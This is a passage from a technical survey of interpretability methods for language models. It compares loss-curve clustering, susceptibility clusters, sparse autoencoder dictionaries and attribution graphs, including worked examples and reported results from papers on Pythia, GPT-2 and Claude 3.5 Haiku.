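Of the tests for a unit, the clusters do best on recurrence, since each coherent one collects the same behaviour from different documents. There is little evidence on rediscovery. The clusters change with the number requested, and the results on children's stories show that the method works on a second model, but not that it finds the same units there. In the original study, Michaud and colleagues didn't test any cluster by intervention, and the method doesn't identify a part of the model to remove. They describe the clusters as examples of skills for further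 study, not as explanations of how the model works. They also didn't check whether descriptions such as "continues a numerical sequence" predict the model's behaviour on new text.

If the hypothesis is correct, a full list of quanta could replace the network with something much more compressed and closer to readable code. A list of 400 groups of tokens is far from that. Its coverage is also unknown, because the sample of 10,000 tokens excluded repeated sequences and all tokens the model predicted poorly. If most tokens are polygenic, an algorithm that puts each token in exactly one cluster can at best describe part of how the model predicts them.

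## Skills identified by clustering loss curves

Researchers can also group predictions by when the model learned to make them. If a model suddenly improves at two kinds of prediction at the same point in training, one newly learned skill may explain both improvements. The average loss can hide such moments, as in this invented example with two equally large groups of tokens:

| Training step | Loss on group A | Loss on group B | Average loss |
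|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average loss falls by 0.8 every 100 steps, but nearly all of group A's improvement comes before step 200 and most of group B's comes after. Someone who clustered the tokens by their loss curves would find both groups without knowing what the tokens in each had in common.

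### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

A loss curve for each token still mixes the effects of every skill the token depends on. To separate them, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss a second time, by direction in weight space. A model with nine million weights is a point in a space with nine million dimensions, and training moves that point. A direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. If training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the movement along direction $b$ changes the loss on example $x$ by about

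$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \times \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss in that direction, and the second is the distance moved. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and 0.2 along another, where the slope is 0.5. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.1. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.2. Kangaslahti and colleagues also add a small correction for the curvature of the loss.

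At regular intervals in training, the method selects the direction in parameter space along which the average loss has the highest curvature, among those orthogonal to the directions already selected. It discards directions along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because these probably reflect oscillation rather than learning. For each remaining direction, it adds up each token's loss changes over training to form a curve, drops the tokens whose curves rise, and clusters the rest. Because each direction is clustered separately, a token that needs several skills can belong to several clusters, which clustering gradients did not allow.

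### Carrying in addition

They first tried the method on a small transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. They knew of two kinds of skill to look for. One is producing the digit in a given position, and the other is carrying. In 457 + 268 = 725, for example, the tens and hundreds digits each depend on a carry. The table gives the percentage of carries in the purest cluster each method found, and the percentage of clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

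| Basis for the clusters | Carries in purest cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss curves | 51 | 0 |
| Single weights | 79 | 2 |
| Random directions | 90 | 3 |
| High-curvature directions | 97 | 36 |

Clustering whole loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but not the carries. If the numbers are random, about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster in which 51 per cent do is hardly better than chance. The cluster in which 97 per cent of digits receive a carry contained 74 per cent of the carries, excluding tokens the algorithm left out as outliers.

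The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose their clustering settings and directions partly for how well they worked on this task. A method that clusters up to 50 directions also has more chances to produce a pure cluster than one that clusters whole curves once. The result for random directions suggests that carrying affects the loss along many directions, so no single direction is likely to be "the carrying skill". The choice of direction mattered more for finding late breakthroughs.

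The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple pattern of parts of speech could describe. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositive phrases (as in "Paris, the capital of France") and the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, changed in opposite ways. Clustering whole loss curves found only a simpler skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens. The labels cover only grammar, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten most typical examples in each cluster, so other kinds of skill could have gone unnoticed.

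### Why learning at the same time is weak evidence

There is some evidence that the time at which a model learns a token isn't specific to one training run. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a validation set. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random seeds. They also reconstructed the shape of the average loss curve from the distribution of learning times, using the same shape for every drop.

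Two tokens can have the same learning time for unrelated reasons. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured 12,600 Wikipedia tokens every 200 steps over 14,000 steps, or 70 intervals. Even if every token depended on its own skill, an average of 180 tokens would have their largest improvement in the same interval. The theory of quanta also predicts coincidences, because a skill that is twice as hard as another but needed twice as often should take equally long to learn. Comparing whole curves along several directions makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

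A sharp drop in loss can involve several parts of a network. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) attributes the drop that occurs when induction heads form to three interacting subcircuits, which clustering loss curves by time would treat as one skill.

Clustering could also split a skill or miss it if the model learns the skill gradually, or applies it to common words long before rare ones. The date of a breakthrough alone doesn't show that the model learned anything suddenly. An S-shaped curve fitted to a slow decline still has a midpoint, and the formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues use to date breakthroughs picks the sharpest bend in a curve, however slight. The formula is probably not just detecting noise, because random directions produced few late breakthroughs.

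### Recovering units from a model that names numbers

Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in a three-layer transformer trained on 300 examples to convert numerals into English words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". They assume that each input either requires a given quantum or doesn't.

For each layer, they estimated how much the training update at time $t$ should help prediction $e$, by comparing the gradient for that prediction with the gradient for the whole training set. They then approximated these values as

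$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t),$$

where $a_q(e)$ is 1 if the prediction uses unit $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_q(t)$ shows when the model learned that unit. They kept adding units until the next one would explain less than 3 per cent of the original variation in its layer. This gave 13 units, and a prediction could use several. One was active mainly when the model had to decide that the number was complete. Learning time still affects the result, however. If two skills in the same layer have the same curve and no prediction uses both, the equation merges them into one unit.

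The 13 units explained 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in each layer. A method that also had 13 components, but did not require each prediction to either use a component or not, explained 75 to 79 per cent. The yes-or-no description therefore misses much of what happened during training.

To test the units, the team built a second network from them, with about a third as many parameters, and trained it to imitate the transformer. On new numbers, the two networks produced the same word 84.7 per cent of the time, but the copy named only 46 per cent of the numbers fully correctly, against 70 per cent for the original. The researchers also wrote short descriptions of when each unit should be active and checked them on new examples. Six of the 13 descriptions scored at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Deleting the messages that pass between units lowered the copy's accuracy by 8 percentage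 points. But that experiment changed the copy, and Minniti and colleagues say someone still has to check whether such interventions reflect mechanisms in the original transformer.

### Clusters from small changes to the weights

Another group of methods works without the training history. Researchers make many small random changes to a trained model's weights, keeping the average loss low, and record the loss on each example. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, the examples probably depend on some of the same weights. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested this on a transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97 (where numbers wrap around after 96). The method separated the two operations and also found a small third group, in which the number to be divided was zero. A model can answer these without dividing, because the result is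 always zero.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied a related measurement, called a susceptibility, to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. For attention head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, it is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right].$$

Here $\phi_C$ measures how much the average loss changes when only that head's weights $w$ vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance estimates how the head would respond if the token appeared slightly more often in the training data. Each token gets one number per head, or 16 numbers in a smaller model that *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped this way.

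The team computed these numbers for 780,000 tokens, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups with many links between their members and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for emphasis. Others group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. One contains line breaks in text with a limited line length, a behaviour that clustering gradients had also identified.

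Gordon and colleagues read a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of them, more than 90 per cent of the tokens fitted one theme. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a sparse autoencoder feature, although the features came from a larger Pythia model. Tokens from the same cluster also still grouped together when the team recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens did not. However, new searches in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. All these models learned from the same text, so the agreement may show that they respond to the same patterns but not that they process them in the same way.

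### What would give a cluster causal support

Adam and colleagues describe their method as a way to find correlations and suggest hypotheses. To show that a cluster depends on one skill, researchers need an intervention that affects the whole cluster but not comparable predictions. For the carrying cluster, they could move the weights back along the relevant direction and check whether performance drops more on sums with carries than on equally difficult sums without them. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not report such a test.

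Researchers can also test a cluster by changing the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities from a three-million-parameter model to find the tokens most closely tied to its induction heads. Giving those tokens more weight in training made the heads form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed the heads or prevented them from forming. They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that could be classified perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by only counting whether there are equally many of each kind. Reweighting examples according to their susceptibilities changed how many of the models learned each rule. This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about mechanisms. But showing a model fewer examples of several unrelated skills would delay them all, so such an experiment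 supports a cluster best if extra training on some of its members also speeds up learning on members left out of that training.

### Human choices and remaining gaps

Researchers chose the measurements, text and thresholds for these searches, though they didn't have to name the skills beforehand. The number of units depends on these choices. When Minniti and colleagues lowered their threshold from 3 to 1 per cent, they got 22 units instead of 13. Researchers also interpreted the clusters, with help from a part-of-speech tagger for the Wikipedia model and Claude Opus 4.5 for the Pythia clusters.

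The clusters recur across many texts, and the overlap between susceptibility clusters and sparse autoencoder features is encouraging evidence that different methods can rediscover the same structure. Evidence on prediction comes mainly from the number-naming model, where about half the descriptions worked well on new examples. The smaller copy of that model comes closest to a compression test, but its size doesn't include the information needed to correct its mistakes. The largest gap is in evidence from interventions, since the experiments on training data tested induction heads and bracket rules but not the hundreds of clusters from ordinary text. Coverage is also incomplete, because Kangaslahti and colleagues set aside about half of the Wikipedia tokens for each direction before clustering, and the search in Pythia excluded the dense central mass of tokens, where it found no clear boundaries.

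## Dictionary features found by sparse autoencoders

While clustering sorts a model's predictions into groups, a sparse autoencoder splits up the activations behind each prediction. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoder is trained to find that list, which is called its dictionary. Researchers often call the items in it features, but "entries" is safer because an item may not correspond to anything the model uses.

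### How the method works

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and gives each entry a strength, which is zero for most entries. The decoder then multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results to get $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zeros, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises

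$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose $x$ is (3, 4), the constants are zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 reconstruct $x$ exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single entry. The penalty also makes the learned strength slightly too low, since lowering it from 5 to 4.95 reduces the total loss from 0.5 to 0.4975. A popular variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ highest strengths. If its encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each entry, the strengths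 are 3, 4 and 5, and $k = 1$ keeps only the 5.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labeled text or chosen task, because the target is the activation vector itself. But the training objective measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations, not how well it captures what the model does with them. A direction in which activations vary widely adds a lot to the reconstruction error even if later layers ignore it, while a small but important signal adds little. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) addresses this by training dictionaries to preserve the model's output, and transcoders address it by learning to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

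Ordinary dictionaries preserve most of the information that later layers use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-2 small with a dictionary's reconstructions of them. Setting these activations to zero would badly damage the model's predictions. A dictionary of 768 entries avoided 91.5 per cent of that damage, and one of 98,304 entries avoided 98 per cent.

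### Why entries look like features

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained dictionaries on two Pythia models. To measure how interpretable each entry was, they had a language model describe it from samples of text, then use the description to predict how strongly the entry would activate on other text. An entry's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. Entries scored higher on average than random directions or single coordinates of the activation vector, though the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer. Some descriptions were poor. Among the first five entries in one dictionary, the one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

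Interventions on some entries also had the expected effects. One entry was active on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly lowered the logit of "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English. Cunningham and colleagues then tested the dictionary on the indirect-object task, using pairs of sentences with different names for the indirect object. They copied entry strengths from one sentence to the other until Pythia-410M's output on the second sentence approached its output on the first. This took fewer changes than doing the same with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They used the task to choose which entries to change, but not to train the dictionary.

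Larger dictionaries seem to add rarer concepts. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a larger dictionary had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. We would expect this if each entry covers one feature, because leaving out a rare feature adds little to the average error, so a small dictionary is more accurate if it uses its entries for common features.

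However, an interpretable entry does not necessarily reflect anything the model has learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the entries could still get high interpretability scores, probably because even a random network's activations depend on which words it receives.

### Splitting and absorption

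When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow entries often replace one broad entry. This is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe an example from earlier work at Anthropic, where a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

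Splitting makes dictionary entries harder to interpret when it leads to absorption, in which a narrow entry takes over some of the cases that a broad entry should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty is lower if the "lion" entry also carries the information about the first letter. The general entry is then inactive on "lion", although it is active on most other words that start with L. Its description would therefore lead a reader to predict wrongly that it is active on "lion", and removing the entry would not remove the information that "lion" starts with L.

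*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting and absorption using the first letters of words. Two entries identified words beginning with L much better than the best single entry did, which indicates splitting, but a second entry hardly helped for N. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries, so the settings that produce more specific entries also make the general ones less reliable.

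### Whether a dictionary is complete and indivisible

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small and "stitched" entries from larger ones into smaller ones. An added entry that improves the reconstruction contains information the smaller dictionary was missing, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had.

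Entries whose direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. The team measured likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted an entry as missing from the smaller dictionary if its similarity to every entry there was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One was for the phrase "make sure". On text where that entry was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 22 per cent higher than on other text, while the second-smallest dictionary's error was 13 per cent higher.

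Larger dictionaries are more complete, but they often combine features that could be separate. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries can represent a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one active entry, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The entry (0.6, 0.8) in the numerical example had the same advantage over (1, 0) and (0, 1).

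Leask and colleagues tested how common such combinations are by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary, treating each entry's direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each original entry. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time.

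However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions. The rest may include what is specific to Einstein, and related concepts could have similar directions even if the model uses each as a single unit. The experiment therefore shows that many entries are partly combinations of others, but it does not rule out that the model sometimes uses a combination as a whole.

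### Training the same dictionary twice

Even when dictionary size is fixed, the entries an autoencoder learns vary with the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 entries, on the same activations from Pythia-160M in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the entries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained the Pythia dictionary with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical run's entries appeared in no other run.

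Shared entries were easier to interpret on average, but some of the unshared ones had clear descriptions. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that another of the same size finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

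Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table compares several types of autoencoder at similar levels of sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$.

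| Type | Active entries | Variation explained (%) | Stable entries (%) | Unstable entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The types of autoencoder whose dictionaries agree most between training runs also tend to reconstruct the activations less well. More training improved stability, but about 8 per cent of TopK entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Interpretability scores could be high for both the trained and the random GPT-2, but few entries were stable for the random one, so stability is a useful check on those scores.

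Removing the unstable entries damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries' descriptions were also more often about surface details, such as fragments of words.

Different runs might also encode the same information in different ways. The unstable entries spanned a similar space from run to run, even though individual entries rarely reappeared. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared space had an effective size of about 60 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, which is far too large to treat as a single unit.

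The team also improved agreement between runs by pooling entries from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the entries that reappeared most often and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. This procedure requires training several dictionaries to get one, and it selects for agreement between runs of a single method, so the runs could share a bias. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pursues the same goal by constraining the autoencoder's weights during training.

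### The circle of weekdays

Some disagreement may arise because a feature isn't a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order. They consider a multidimensional feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent, because its horizontal position narrows down its vertical position.

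Two axes are enough to describe the plane of a circle, but most points then require two active entries. The sparsity penalty favours placing many entries around the circle, so that one or two nearby entries can describe any point. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) demonstrated this "tiling" on an artificial circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of entries increased from 4 to 8 and then to 24.

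The researchers worry that a large dictionary could use its entries to divide common features more finely instead of representing rare ones. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. But when the feature's points could vary in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped at about two entries per dimension. The weekday circle in GPT-2 does vary in this way, so real dictionaries may avoid the problem, but the researchers leave the question open.

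Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found tiling in dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with different entries covering different days of the week. Among the entries for calendar years, some were active for years with the same last digit and others for years in the same decade. They argue that the natural unit is the whole group of entries, and that dictionaries trained from different seeds differ partly because many tilings describe the same curve equally well. However, tiling a circle evenly would not by itself produce many unmatched entries. If two runs each place eight entries evenly around the circle, every entry lies within 22.5 degrees of one from the other run, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Entries can differ more between runs when the feature has more dimensions.

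Interventions show that the circle can affect the model's answers. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is", then moved the starting day to another position on the circle and replaced the remaining activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word. The plane found from dictionary entries in Mistral also worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the weekday activations. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. Feucht and colleagues' work on calendar questions suggests that a model can store a day on a circle but calculate the answer with ordinary addition.

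The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues reported that "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's activations towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving them equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

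Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved towards the centre along the line for one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are already separate categories, so the result may not extend to something like colour. If they are right about weekdays, a dictionary with one entry per day describes the model fairly well, though it leaves out the order of the days.

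### Different dictionaries for different purposes

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. One person may need to know only that a model has recognised base64, while another may study how it handles the digits in base64 text. This resembles Dupré's view that the same things can be sorted in several ways, each based on real similarities. Choosing a dictionary to suit the task is also enough for many practical uses, such as safety audits, where an informative dictionary entry can be useful even if another training run would not find it.

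This reply works well for splitting, since a broad entry and its narrower replacements can all be accurate. It works less well for differences between random seeds, because two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, don't differ in resolution, and a researcher who uses only one may miss a feature without knowing it. Absorption is a problem at any resolution, because the entry's description is wrong about the exceptions. So there is probably no single correct dictionary, but some are better than others, and researchers can compare them by how well their entries predict the model's behaviour and the effects of interventions.

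### Human choices and the six tests

Researchers choose the layer, the text, the type of autoencoder, the dictionary size and the sparsity level. They also choose how similar two entries must be to count as the same, and raising this threshold above 0.7 lowers the share of stable entries.

Dictionary features recur across many texts. Interventions on the features for apostrophes and weekdays had the expected effects, but these are a few selected examples from dictionaries with thousands of features. Predictions based on feature descriptions are often accurate but fail on the exceptions left by absorption. About half of the TopK features in GPT-2 reappear in nearly every training run, and about a tenth reappear in almost none.

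A TopK dictionary describes each activation vector with 64 active entries instead of 768 numbers. But the autoencoder contains about 25 million numbers, more than three times as many as the GPT-2 layer it was trained on, so it saves space only when it describes a very large number of activations. The dictionary's clearest advantage over the circuits and clusters is its coverage, because it applies to every token and explains about 89 per cent of the variation in that layer's activations. Those activations are part of the model's state, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the entries explain.

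## Attribution graphs on arbitrary prompts and the patterns that recur in them

A dictionary trained on one layer can show that a model represents Texas at some point in a prompt, but not which earlier features led to that representation or how it affects the next token. An attribution graph adds those connections. To study how a model identifies indirect objects, researchers needed sentence templates, comparison sentences and a score. An attribution graph needs only a prompt and the token to explain, so researchers can make one for nearly any text. But each graph describes a single prediction, and a unit native to the model should appear in many graphs.

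### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing features from layer to layer. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a sparse autoencoder feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it avoids this problem by learning to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few features active at a time. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction in the input and writes to another in the output.

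Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the approximation $\hat y^{\ell}$ of the MLP's output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

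As in a JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature has a learned threshold, and training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, but here both terms cover all layers. When a model strengthens the same signal over several layers, one cross-layer feature can represent that signal in all of them, which simplifies the graphs.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The team tested this on an 18-layer model, leaving out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it to predict. On 50 per cent of the remaining prompts, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's. Errors build up through the layers because those in early layers change the inputs to later ones.

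To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to the others) at their values in the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only for that prompt, and it might still compute that output by a different mechanism. Error nodes have no inputs, so their contribution remains unexplained.

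### Computing and pruning the connections

Once the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed, every direct influence between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's strength multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_{\ell}\,e_t.$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads, and $J_{\ell}$ is the combined effect of the frozen attention and the residual stream in between. Suppose the source writes (2, 1) at a single layer, attention passes on half of it, and the target reads the direction (0.5, −0.2). The weight is 0.5 × (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2) = 0.4. If the source strength is 3, the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The edges entering a feature add up exactly to its strength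 before the threshold.

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they show the information that attention moves between positions but not why the model moved it. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by making the name-mover heads attend less to "John". An attribution graph would treat that shift in attention as fixed and so omit a central step.

About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes, usually by hand.

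### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

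The graph contains both routes, a longer one through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which feed a group of features that the team labelled "say Austin" because it raises the logit of the "Austin" token. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also feeds "say Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength, a stronger change than ablation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku name things that weren't capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

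The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence than the changes in its features, because the team's procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that some effects on earlier features will agree with the graph, but it doesn't guarantee that Haiku will answer "Sacramento". The team also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

Graphs can also overturn a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But when it had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The team could change the predicted last word by replacing these features with ones for "green", but only at that line break. They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

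Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, which they describe as a "biased sample" that captures a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These cases show that Haiku can use an intermediate step or plan a rhyme, but not how much of its computation works this way.

### Shared structures and shared features

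Some structures appear in several of the published graphs. The graphs for state capitals, rhymes and a made-up acronym all end in features that promote a particular word. In the acronym example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for producing that word's first letter, and these feed "say DAG". Parallel routes are also common. In the acronym graph, each group of features affects the output both directly and through later groups. The state capitals graph likewise has a shortcut to Austin alongside the route through Texas.

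Such resemblances depend on how people group and name the features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced this judgement with fixed rules. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using questions in four domains, such as the capital of the state containing a city or the founder of the company that makes a product. They tested each graph's features on four or five related prompts to see which words each feature responded to.

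One feature in the Dallas graph was active on the final "is", so it might have represented only that word. On other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and it was most active just before the word "capital", so its label under the rules was "say capital". Other features responded to a single word, to several words for one concept, or diffusely to a whole relationship.

Birardi and Paulo also measured how many features two graphs have in common. The table gives the average overlap, calculated as intersection over union.

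| Domain | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Characters and authors | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
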